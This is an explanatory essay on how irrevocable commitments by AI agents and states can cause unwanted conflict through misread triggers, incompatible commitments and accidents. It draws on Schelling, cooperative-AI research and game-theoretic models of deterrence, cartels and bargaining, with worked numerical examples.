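# Conflict caused by error and misperception when AI agents are irrevocably committed

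## What an irrevocable commitment is and how it can cause an unwanted conflict

An irrevocable commitment is a policy that its owner can no longer change or stop once it is in force, whatever the owner learns later. Economists and strategists have studied such commitments since the 1950s, mostly as a way to make threats believable in wage talks, lawsuits and nuclear deterrence. Artificial intelligence researchers have returned to the subject because software may be able to bind itself or its owner more tightly than people usually can. But a policy that nobody can stop will run even when its owner has misread the situation, which can cause a conflict that no party wanted.

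The standard illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers head for each other on a narrow road, and each must either swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little prestige and the other gains a little. If both go straight, they crash, which is far worse for each than losing prestige. Each cell of the table gives driver A's payoff first and driver B's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

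| | B swerves | B goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does best by going straight if B swerves and by swerving if B goes straight. So there are two stable outcomes, one where A wins and one where B wins, and the payoffs alone don't determine which will occur. A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to go straight. If that probability is p, swerving gives A −p on average and going straight gives 1 − 11p, so with these payoffs A should swerve if p is above one in ten. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each driver goes straight at random one time in ten. Two drivers who play this way crash in one game out of a hundred, even though neither has made a mistake.

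Now suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. A can no longer swerve, so B must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, and swerves. Giving up the option to swerve has won A the game and removed the one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash.

According to Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment*, this works only if the move is observable and irreversible. If B knows that A keeps a spare wheel under the seat, throwing the wheel out changes nothing. If B doesn't see the throw, it is worse than useless, because A can no longer swerve. Suppose B will go straight unless he sees A throw the wheel, and he sees it in time with probability s. Throwing it gives A an average payoff of 11s − 10, compared with −1 for swerving, so A does better by throwing it only if s is above 9/11, or about 82%.

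### Why a costly threat meets with doubt

The general argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling points out that some threats merely announce what the threatener would do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked, and there is little reason to doubt these. But people also threaten to do things that would hurt both sides, such as ramming a car that doesn't yield or calling an expensive strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener has no reason to do these things before the other side acts, and none afterwards, because the threat has then failed and carrying it out only adds a loss. The other side can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt the threat.

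Schelling's solution is for the threatener to remove his own ability to choose later. His plainest example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so he has little reason to believe the buyer's announcement that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. $16,000 is now his real limit, and he only has to show the seller the written bet to prove it. The buyer has left the seller what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a loss for both.

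Schelling writes of threats, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." If punishment is sure to follow when someone crosses the line, nobody crosses it and nobody gets punished. Much of the case for irrevocable threats rests on this reasoning, which holds only if nothing but a deliberate crossing triggers the punishment. In another of his examples, a person who visibly carries explosives and has given up control over them may deter an assailant better than one who holds the switch. But a bad stumble could also set off the explosives and kill everyone nearby.

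### The terms, with an example

Suppose a state installs a gun battery on its coast and declares that the battery will fire on any foreign vessel that crosses a marked line at sea. The state is the threatener and its neighbour is the target. If nobody can call off the battery once it is running, the commitment is irrevocable and the state is a *committed agent*, which means it will carry out its threat when the trigger condition is met, even if doing so is then against its interest. A *bluffer* makes the same declaration but leaves the guns unloaded.

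The *trigger* is the observed condition on which the committed agent acts. In this example, it is a radar track beyond the line, not an actual ship there. A *false positive* is a track that registers when no vessel has crossed, and α is how often this happens. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that a real crossing registers. A crossing that does not register is a miss, or false negative.

*Execution* means carrying out the threat. It harms the threatener by an amount K (through a broken trade treaty, perhaps a war) and the target by an amount L (the loss of the ship and its crew). The target's *temptation*, g, is what it would gain by crossing the line unpunished, such as the catch from a good fishing ground. The *value of compliance*, v, is what the threatener gains when the target respects the line.

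*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks it is that the battery will fire if a vessel crosses. The target can be wrong, either by believing a bluff or by doubting an agent that really is committed. *Resolve* is how much loss a party will bear before it gives way, and usually only that party knows it. A threat can therefore fail even when the target believes it and every sensor works. For example, a neighbour whose coastal towns are going hungry may send its boats across the line even though it fully expects to lose some of them.

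### Stubbornness is not irrevocability

An agent can sincerely intend to carry out a threat without being irrevocably committed to it. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints a passage from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, where he remarks that nations sometimes bluff and sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds. A nation that makes a sincere threat can do this because it has kept the ability to stop. In the 1956 essay, Schelling imagines a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Bloodshot eyes are good evidence of resolve, but the man can still change his mind.

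*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls a commitment device "soft" when it changes what an agent has reason to do, for example through a penalty, and "hard" when it removes options altogether. Only the hard kind makes a commitment irrevocable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "commitment" for both kinds, covering any case where going back on one's word is impossible or would leave the agent much worse off.

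Fewer commitments are irrevocable than appear to be. The house buyer's bet looks solid, but Schelling notes that the seller can offer the other bettor a modest sum to release the buyer. The other bettor might as well accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A commitment of this kind is weak if anyone with the power to cancel it can easily be persuaded to do so.

Designers sometimes soften a commitment deliberately. An *escape clause* is a condition, written in advance, under which the commitment does not apply. For example, the battery holds fire on any vessel showing a distress signal. An *override* lets someone stop an execution after the trigger has registered. A *hotline* carries information between the parties in a crisis but does not stop an execution by itself.

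### Ways to bind an AI agent

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the methods they do have are ambiguous or only occasionally available. AI agents might be different because of a few mechanisms, each of which has a human precursor.

One way to commit irrevocably is to send a delegate with fixed instructions. Schelling describes a negotiator whose orders visibly cannot be changed, perhaps because his principal has sent him too far away for a new message to reach him in time. An AI system could build or appoint a successor with instructions that the other side can audit and nobody can later edit. Theorists have studied the extreme case, in which programs read each other's source code before they choose. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term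 Risk, expresses doubt about how far this idea applies to real systems, because modern AI consists of large learned networks whose code shows little about what they will do. The post also points out that an agent could arrange something in its surroundings before letting auditors inspect it, and even better inspection of the agent itself would not reveal this. One reader of the post suggested partly getting around the networks' opacity by running a copy of the other agent in staged situations and watching what it does.

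Self-executing contracts, or "smart contracts", are another means of commitment. They are programs, usually on a shared ledger, that move money or other assets when they register that a stated condition has been met. Dafoe and colleagues list them, along with trusted hardware (chips that let an outsider check which program is running), among the technologies that let people hand quite sophisticated conditional commitments to machines without any central authority. The house buyer's bet was a weak commitment because the seller could approach the man who held it. Without a central authority, a well-built contract on a ledger may have no such person to approach.

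Another kind of irrevocable commitment is a weapon system with authority to launch. The usual example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which was built to ensure a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) takes from Schelling the lesson that an adversary should think twice before escalating against a powerful system that its owner does not fully control.

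Threats may well be easiest to make credible with crude commitment devices. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains that sophisticated commitments need the other side's help with verification, and the victim of a threat has little interest in helping. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill the hostage. A simple automatic mechanism needs much less cooperation because outsiders can easily see how it works. But simple mechanisms also have simple triggers, and the same post warns that choosing a workable trigger takes a good understanding of the environment and the other parties. The most believable threats may therefore rely on the least discerning sensors.

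No ordinary chat model today is irrevocably committed to anything. If a model writes that it will retaliate, the company that runs it can still switch it off, rewrite its instructions or retrain it, and a user can often persuade it to change its position. Even an instruction never to concede is revocable as long as somebody can change it. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were "not yet widespread". An owner could connect a chat model to a contract or weapon that cannot be recalled, but the irrevocability would then come from the contract or weapon.

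### Three routes to a conflict that nobody wanted

In the coastal battery example, suppose the threat is fully credible and the neighbour has every intention of staying behind the line.

The first route to unwanted conflict is a misread trigger. Suppose a fishing boat is a mile short of the line, but the radar places it a mile beyond and the battery fires. The neighbour complied with the threat and lost a boat anyway. Better engineering can lower α, but designers who need the threat to be credible are also pushed towards triggers prone to this kind of error. Schelling advises a threatener to leave as little room for judgment as possible and to attach the threat to visible acts, even if that means punishing people for carrying weapons instead of using them, or for being near a crime instead of committing it. Such acts are easy to observe, but punishing them will also catch people who meant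 no harm, and an executor without discretion cannot spare them.

The second route is incompatible commitments, where two or more parties make commitments that cannot all be honoured without conflict. While the state was installing its battery, the neighbour was sending out an unmanned convoy with unchangeable orders to sail through the same water. In a milder example from Schelling, two people bargain by post, and an offer binds its author from the moment of signing, though the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter is delivered, each is bound to a price the other can no longer accept, and there is no sale. Neither bargainer bluffed or misread a signal. Either commitment would have worked well on its own, but each bargainer learned of the other's only after making their own.

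The third route is an accident after which nobody can back down. Suppose a patrol boat's engine fails and the current carries it over the line, and this time the radar is right. The crew explains by radio, and both governments know what has happened and want no shots fired, but the battery fires because its commitment can't be revoked. Schelling saw that after a threat fails but before it is carried out, both sides would like to undo the commitment, since there is nothing left to deter. He thought they might still fail, because different ways of undoing it favour different parties. But he was writing there about threats that rest on reputation, where a clever excuse can sometimes release the threatener. Under an irrevocable commitment, the parties may agree completely about what they want and still be unable to act on it.

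### How the Cooperative AI literature puts the worry

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, became interested in commitment mainly because they wanted more of it. Dafoe and colleagues show why with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other's best move is then to cooperate, and the dilemma disappears. Dafoe and colleagues also note that a device that makes promises credible will make threats credible too, so it can be used for coercion. They suggest, as a question for research, that devices that need several parties' consent, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than those an agent can use alone.

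Hammond and colleagues warn of error as well as coercion. They argue that making a threat through an AI agent effectively takes the human out of the loop, even where the threat would deter something harmful, and they give the example of a false positive in a nuclear submarine's warning system. They also mention incompatible commitments and the danger of a "commitment race" in which each party hurries to bind itself first. They add that in a large network of agents, commitments triggered by a few could set off others and do far more damage than the original dispute.

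Hammond and colleagues point out that a threat made through a machine may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so the owner who most wants the other side to believe the threat has the most reason to remove the human. They propose keeping people in the loop where the stakes are high and designing agents that can renegotiate a commitment when circumstances change. Schelling had already identified the drawback of such remedies in 1956, when he wrote that any loophole the threatened party can see makes the threat less credible. Hammond and colleagues don't estimate how much their remedies would reduce unwanted conflict or how much they would weaken threats, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

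## Models of misread triggers: what a mistaken execution costs and what the threat gains

A small model of the coastal battery gives rough estimates of the harm a misread trigger does. The unit of time is one year, and at the start of each year the neighbour decides whether to send its boats over the line. The battery is irrevocable, and the neighbour knows it.

If the neighbour crosses, it gains g and loses L with probability d, so on average it gets g − dL. If it stays behind the line it gains nothing, but it still loses L with probability α, which comes to −αL on average. It does at least as well by complying when −αL ≥ g − dL, or

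(d − α)L ≥ g.

The neighbour responds to the *extra* risk it takes on by crossing, so one more percentage point of false positives weakens the threat exactly as much as one more point of misses. If α were as high as d, the battery would be equally likely to fire on innocent and guilty boats, and the threat would give the neighbour no reason not to cross, however big the guns.

The state gains v when the neighbour complies, and it pays K whenever the battery fires by mistake. If running the battery costs nothing otherwise, and the neighbour would have crossed without it, the commitment pays only when

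αK < v.

The economics of crime has long used the same compliance condition, with L as a fine and a false positive as a wrongful conviction. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces the result that the two errors weaken deterrence equally to a 1986 paper by Ivan Png, and shows that it holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Suppose a fisherman has savings of 100, could make 44 by crossing, and values money by its square root, so that each extra coin matters less to him than the last. Losing 100 lowers his satisfaction by 10 units if he stayed at home, but by only about 5.4 if he has just made the 44. For him, a one-point rise in the false positive rate therefore weakens deterrence nearly twice as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate.

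The legal scholar Henrik Lando argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2006) that the standard view overstates the damage, because committing a crime does not remove the risk of being convicted of someone else's. His example is a man considering robbing a bank. If the man stays at home, there is no robbery for a court to wrongly convict him of, and he runs the risk of being blamed for a different robbery whether he stays at home or not. Similarly, the battery might mistake a third country's trawler for one of the neighbour's and punish the neighbour for it, whatever the neighbour's own boats were doing. This is a fair objection where punishments add up, as with one boat lost today and another next month. It is weaker where the threat is a war that can happen only once, because a target that may well suffer the war anyway has less to lose by crossing. The objection does not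 affect the second condition, since the state incurs K for a mistaken execution whatever caused the mistake.

### A threat larger than deterrence needs

Suppose the battery detects 95% of crossings (d = 0.95) and has a 1% chance of a false positive each year (α = 0.01). Let g and v both be 10, and suppose each side loses 100 in an execution. Crossing would then raise the neighbour's expected loss by 94 for a gain of 10, so it complies. The state gains 10 a year and loses 1 on average to errors, so the commitment leaves it better off.

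Suppose the state replaces the guns with a weapon that would inflict a loss of 10,000 on each side. The neighbour was already complying, so the larger threat gains the state nothing more. The state's expected loss from errors rises from 1 to 100 a year, while its gain from the threat stays at 10. The neighbour also loses 100 a year on average, even though it complies.

With this sensor, the smallest threat that works is about 10.7. If K shrinks along with L, the state then loses only about 0.11 a year to errors. If the state could always choose the smallest sufficient threat, the commitment would leave it better off at any false positive rate up to about 47%. A state can therefore tolerate a bad sensor when the punishment is proportionate to the temptation. The danger comes from weapons or other punishments available only in very large sizes.

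In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails. An overgenerous promise therefore wastes money, while an oversized threat is merely superfluous if it works. But if the threat might fail, the threatener has a reason to prefer a moderate one. Someone who has only a grenade but would rather threaten with tear gas can scale down the threat by committing to a chance of setting the grenade off, rather than a certainty.

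The same approach also works for the 10,000-point weapon. Suppose the state binds itself to a lottery in which the weapon fires on one trigger in 500. Crossing then adds 18.8 points to the neighbour's expected loss, which is still more than 10, and the state's expected yearly loss from errors drops from 100 to 0.2. Any chance between roughly 1 in 940 and 1 in 10 satisfies both conditions. The state has to bind itself to the lottery as firmly as it would to a certain response, because after a trigger it would prefer not to hold the lottery at all.

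Schelling analyzed the same problem for a different kind of failure, in which the target crosses the line despite the threat. He too found a lower limit, below which the threat does not deter, and an upper limit, above which failures do too much harm. Sometimes the lower limit exceeds the upper one and no threat is worth making. *Brinkmanship*, a textbook chapter on the Cuban missile crisis, shows how fast the upper limit falls as war is rated worse. With its payoffs, the United States can tolerate a 27% chance of Soviet defiance if it rates nuclear war at −10, but only a 3% chance if it rates war at −100. The chapter adds that a threatened action may also occur by accident after the opponent has complied, as in the battery model.

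Yearly averages give little idea of how such a commitment would look to its owner. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one false execution within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The owner of the 10,000-point weapon therefore has a 74% chance of seeing three decades of perfect compliance, gaining 10 points every year, and concluding that the commitment was an excellent decision.

One per cent a year is also a demanding standard for a machine. A system that checks its sensors every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. To meet that standard, it can misread only about one check in 52 million, assuming the errors are independent.

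### Why most alarms are false when deterrence works

Suppose the radar has just registered a crossing. How likely is it that a boat is really there? By Bayes' rule the answer depends on q, the chance that the neighbour crosses in a given year:

P(crossing | alarm) = qd / (qd + (1 − q)α).

If 100,000 such batteries run for one year, each with a 1% chance of a crossing, there are 1,000 crossings, of which the radar detects 950, and 990 false alarms at the other 99,000 batteries. An alarm is therefore genuine 49% of the time. If better deterrence lowers the chance of a crossing to 0.1%, there are 95 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm is genuine only about 9% of the time. The share falls because there are fewer crossings to detect, although the radar is as accurate as before.

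If a committed agent's threat is credible enough to deter everyone, every alarm is false, so the agent only ever carries out the threat by mistake.

An agent that was free to choose would take this into account and hold its fire, so others might not believe its threat to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks, where a defender sees a noisy signal of whether anyone attacked and who it was. The defender retaliates when the benefit of hitting a guilty attacker, divided by the cost of hitting an innocent one, exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent. If an alarm is 9% likely to be genuine, the benefit must exceed 91% of the cost. Such a defender can never deter attacks completely, because if nobody attacked, it would know that all its alarms were false and ignore them, and then attacking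 would be safe.

One of their examples can be used to measure the effect of irrevocability. An alarm sounds in three-quarters of the periods when a single attacker strikes and in a quarter of the periods when it doesn't. The attacker gains a third as much from a successful attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender's gain from correct retaliation is half the penalty for mistaken retaliation. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes in a quarter of all periods, so half the alarms are genuine, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

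If the defender binds itself to answer slightly more than two-thirds of alarms, whatever it believes about them, its response rate hardly changes, but attacking is no longer worthwhile and the attacks stop. Mistaken retaliation rises from one period in eight to one in six, because there are more quiet periods in which to make a mistake. The irrevocable commitment therefore removes one attack every four periods and adds one mistaken retaliation every 24. This reduces total harm if an attack and a mistaken retaliation are about equally harmful, but it may do far more harm than good if a mistaken retaliation starts a war.

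Better evidence can increase attacks, and commitment also protects the defender from this effect. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, and can find it in a quarter of their attacks. An alarm without the snippet is now less convincing, so the United States answers fewer of those alarms, and the attack rate rises from a quarter to a third. A committed agent avoids this because it doesn't weaken its response when a clue is missing. Cutting false alarms, however, always strengthens deterrence in their model.

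The false positive rate also depends on third parties, as well as the sensor. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. It first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An agent committed to retaliate against Iraq on that evidence would have punished it for the actions of people neither side had considered.

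### Where to set the trigger

Most sensors produce readings that vary in strength, and somebody has to decide how strong a reading must be to count as a crossing. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more misses.

The standard rule for an agent that decides case by case is to compare the harm from the two possible errors. If a false execution is ten times as harmful as letting a real crossing go, the agent should act only when the alarm is more than 10/11 (about 91%) likely to be genuine. If only one case in a thousand is a crossing, the agent needs a reading that is about 10,000 times more likely when a crossing has occurred than when the other side has complied.

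The problem is different for a committed agent, because its threshold affects whether anyone crosses. While the neighbour complies, there are no crossings to miss, so the detection rate matters only through its effect on the neighbour's decision. The designer should therefore pick the strictest threshold that still keeps (d − α)L above g, with some margin in case g is larger than estimated.

The table applies this to the 10,000-point weapon, on the assumption that the sensor's noise follows a bell curve. The spacing between "crossing" and "no crossing" is set to give the 95% and 1% figures used so far.

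| Detection rate | False positives per year | Extra expected loss from crossing | Yearly error cost to the state | State's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 100 | −90 |
| 83% | 1 in 740 | 8,330 | 13.5 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 1 in 28,000 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 15% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1,520 | 0.003 | 10.0 |

A battery that misses half of all crossings still deters someone who stands to gain 10, because a 50% chance of losing 10,000 far outweighs that gain. Giving up the detection it doesn't need makes the state's otherwise ruinous commitment profitable.

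I would not trust the bottom rows very far, a cautious engineer might reply, and the reply would be a good one.

Real errors often have causes other than ordinary noise, such as a software fault or a test signal left running. These can look exactly like a crossing, so no threshold will filter them out. If such faults occur once in a thousand years, the state loses 10 a year on average from them alone, which cancels the whole gain however strict the threshold.

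Baliga and colleagues reach a compatible result for a defender who can commit in advance. In one example, a defender who cannot commit responds to a middling signal half the time and to a strong signal half the time. A defender who can commit responds to the strong signal three-quarters of the time and never to the middling one. Responding more often to the strong signal deters so many attacks that the middling signal is no longer worth acting on. They conclude that a defender should not simply commit to responding more aggressively to every signal.

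A strict standard of evidence has a drawback when potential offenders differ in how tempted they are. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard*, study courts that may convict the wrong person. A higher standard makes such a conviction less likely for any given crime, but it also weakens deterrence, so there are more crimes for which the court could convict an innocent person.

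### Punishment when everyone knows that nobody cheated

In the cases so far, a machine has carried out the punishment because nobody could stop it. Mistaken punishment can also persist among parties who are free to stop. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model, which is of a cartel.

Several firms sell the same product and agree to keep the price high by restricting output. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it also moves with demand, which they can't observe directly. So they agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm switches to its ordinary competitive output for a fixed time, then goes back to restricting output.

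A firm that secretly produces a little more earns a little more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. The firms restrict output in equilibrium because that added risk exactly offsets the added profit. No firm ever cheats, and they all know this because they understand each other's incentives. When the price is low, they know that the only cause was weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. If they didn't, overproducing would carry no risk, and each firm would begin to do it.

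In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend roughly a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, so the pattern probably isn't just theoretical.

Milder punishments do not always reduce this waste. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found that some of the best equilibria in the same model need only two levels of output. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), Pearce explains that a milder punishment needs a wider set of triggering prices, which makes it harder to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Punishing rarely and severely is usually more efficient.

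This seems to contradict the advice to keep threats small. Which is right depends on what happens to errors as the trigger gets stricter. If they almost disappear, as in the bell-curve table, a severe punishment with a very strict trigger does less harm overall than a mild one with a loose trigger. If some errors look just like real violations, a more severe punishment makes each of them more harmful, and the smaller threat is safer. A cartel with years of price data may know which case it is in, but the owner of a new weapon that has never fired probably doesn't.

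### One misread move in repeated play

Agents that deal with each other many times can retaliate in smaller steps, and can stop. The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

The table compares three rules, with both players following the same one. Under permanent retaliation, a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Under tit for tat, a player starts by cooperating, then copies the other's last move. Under tit for two tats, a more forgiving rule, a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. In round 2 both players cooperate, but A misreads B's move as a defection. C is cooperation, D is defection, and A's move is listed first.

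| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Points in rounds 3–6 (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent retaliation | CC | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | 8, 3 |
| Tit for tat | CC | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 10, 10 |
| Tit for two tats | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 12, 12 |

Under permanent retaliation, one misreading ends cooperation for good. If each player misreads 1% of moves, this happens after about 50 rounds on average.

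Tit for tat does better, but the players get stuck taking turns to punish each other. A defects in round 3 over a defection that never happened, B answers in round 4, A answers that in round 5, and so on. Another misreading can end the cycle or make it worse. If misreadings are equally likely in both directions, the players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. This long-run average is the same however rare the misreadings are, although rarer misreadings mean the players take longer to reach it.

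Tit for tat became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which had no noise, meaning that moves never went wrong by accident. *Accident or Intention*, by Au and Nau, notes that tit for tat and other successful rules can do quite badly when moves sometimes do go wrong. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares several ways to fix this. A generous tit for tat, which lets some defections pass, was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, a *contrite* version restored cooperation even faster. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back.

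Contrition helps less against a misread trigger. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the player who made the error can recognize. In the table, A wrongly believes that B defected first, so it sees no reason to be contrite, while B sees an unprovoked attack. Generosity still works because neither player needs to know who was at fault. If each player lets a third of apparent defections pass at random, a misreading leads to two rounds of retaliation on average before cooperation resumes.

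*Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) finds that the rules that do best under noise are generally the most forgiving ones, and that these are also easier to exploit. Irrevocability may make this problem worse. If an agent binds itself to tit for two tats instead of permanent retaliation, misreadings will do much less damage. But an opponent who knows the rule can defect every other round without ever provoking retaliation, and average 4 points to the committed agent's 1.5.

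## Models of clashing commitments: when both sides bind themselves before seeing the other

Incompatible commitments can cause conflict even when every sensor works. The risk depends on how much each side demands and what it can learn about the other before committing.

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 100. Before they meet, each can irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 60. If neither commits, they split the prize equally. If only A commits, B takes the remaining 40, since the alternative is nothing. If both commit, no division satisfies them both and neither gets anything.

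This is a version of chicken in which committing replaces going straight. If neither side can see the other, and nothing indicates which should yield, the natural prediction is again the random equilibrium, in which each commits with some probability p. Committing gives A an average of 60(1 − p), and staying flexible gives 50(1 − p) + 40p. The two are equal when p is 0.2. There is then a 4% chance that both sides commit, and each side gets 48 on average. The same calculation for larger demands gives the following figures.

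| Demand | Chance that each side commits | Chance of conflict | What each side expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A bigger demand wins more from a flexible opponent but leaves that opponent with less, so each side has less reason to yield. With a demand of 80, each side expects 32 instead of the 50 it would get if neither could commit. But neither would unilaterally give up the ability to commit, because the other would then commit every time and leave it with 20.

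### When the cost of backing down is unknown

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, built the first formal model of clashing commitments. Both sides announce their demands at the same time, before either knows how much backing down would hurt it. Each then learns this privately and decides whether to back down. A union leader, for instance, may promise members a large pay rise and only then discover how angry a concession would make them.

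Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) reproduces Crawford's result with a simpler model. With probability q, a bargainer would lose more by backing down than the whole prize is worth, and so is stuck with their demand. Otherwise, backing down carries no penalty. If both bargainers are free to back down and both do, they settle halfway between their demands.

Let q be 0.2, and suppose both sides plan to demand 50. A can do better by demanding 60. B will back down if free, because holding out would risk meeting an opponent who is stuck. A then gets 55 if both are free (64% of the time), 60 if only A is stuck (16%), 50 if only B is stuck (16%) and nothing if both are stuck (4%). That averages 52.8, so demands of 50 each don't last. If both demand 60, neither wants to change. They clash 4% of the time and each expects 48, as in the first row of the table, although neither side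 is choosing at random any more.

Dutta shows that some risk of conflict is unavoidable whenever q is below one half. When q is above one half, an equal split can hold, because someone who demands more and gets stuck will probably face an opponent who is stuck too. But a worse outcome is also possible, and with q at 0.6, both sides might demand 80 and clash 36% of the time.

When commitments rarely bind, the harm is small. With q at 2%, each side would demand 51 and they would clash once in 2,500 negotiations. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds the same pattern, in which the two sides make slightly incompatible demands and almost always compromise. One of his examples is the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour. In July he signed an agreement that included pension cuts and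 labour market liberalization.

### When binding oneself costs a little

Tsipras could change his mind, but Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, study commitments that are closer to irrevocable. Each side chooses whether to try to bind itself to a demand, and which demand. Trying costs a little, as hiring a lawyer would. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability q, and if it does, that side cannot accept less than it demanded.

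Suppose the prize is again 100, split equally if neither side is bound, and an attempt to commit costs 1. Committing to 50 or less wastes money, since a flexible bargainer does at least as well against every opponent without paying. This rules out the peaceful arrangement in which each side commits to exactly half. So each side knows that the other, if bound, has demanded more than half. Any demand above half would clash with that, so a moderate demand is no safer than an extreme one, and it wins less from a flexible opponent. The only sensible choices left are to stay flexible or to demand everything.

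If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side takes the whole prize. In the third, conflict is very likely. With these numbers, each side commits 98% of the time and they clash 96% of the time. They commit this often because a side that yields to someone who demands everything gets nothing, so the small fee is the only reason not to commit.

Now suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q = 90%. If B stays flexible, A expects 94 from trying to commit and 50 from not trying. If B tries to commit, A can gain something only in the 10% of cases where B fails, so A expects 8.5 from trying and 5 from not trying. A should therefore try whatever B does, and so should B. Both attempts then succeed with probability q², here 81%, in which case nobody gets the prize. In this example, both should try for any q below 1, as long as an attempt costs less than 50q(1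 − q).

A small chance of failure removes the two outcomes without conflict. When B's commitment is certain to hold, A gains nothing by binding itself and saves the fee by yielding. When B's commitment might fail, A wants to be bound in case it does. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, describe this as betting on being the only one to succeed. A device that binds its owner 99% of the time is therefore close to the worst kind for two parties in this position, because they clash 98% of the time if the fee is low enough.

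The loss is total only because the commitments last forever. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) describes a later model in which commitments wear off at random, so the parties agree after a delay and divide the prize more evenly. American labour disputes give this model some support, since their chance of ending at any point stays about the same however long they have lasted. British health insurance claims fit less well because they become more likely to settle as time passes. Laboratory tests of binding commitments, such as *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), are recent.

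### Demands that stiffen the other side

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that the chance of being bound is the same whatever anyone demands. Dutta argues that this assumption accounts for much of the conflict they find. If people can back down by accepting a loss, whether they do so depends on how much the other side's demand leaves them.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A demands 90 and B demands 60, and they then learn that backing down would cost either of them 20. B would get 10 and lose 20 by backing down, so B holds firm. A would get 40 and lose 20, which is better than nothing, so A backs down. Because the side that demands more is the one that gives way, each wants to demand slightly less than the other, and this pushes demands down until they are compatible. In Dutta's 2011 model, conflict never occurs if both sides face the same uncertain cost, any value of it is possible, and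 each gets a close estimate of it before deciding whether to back down. If their costs are independent, conflict still disappears provided high costs are likely enough.

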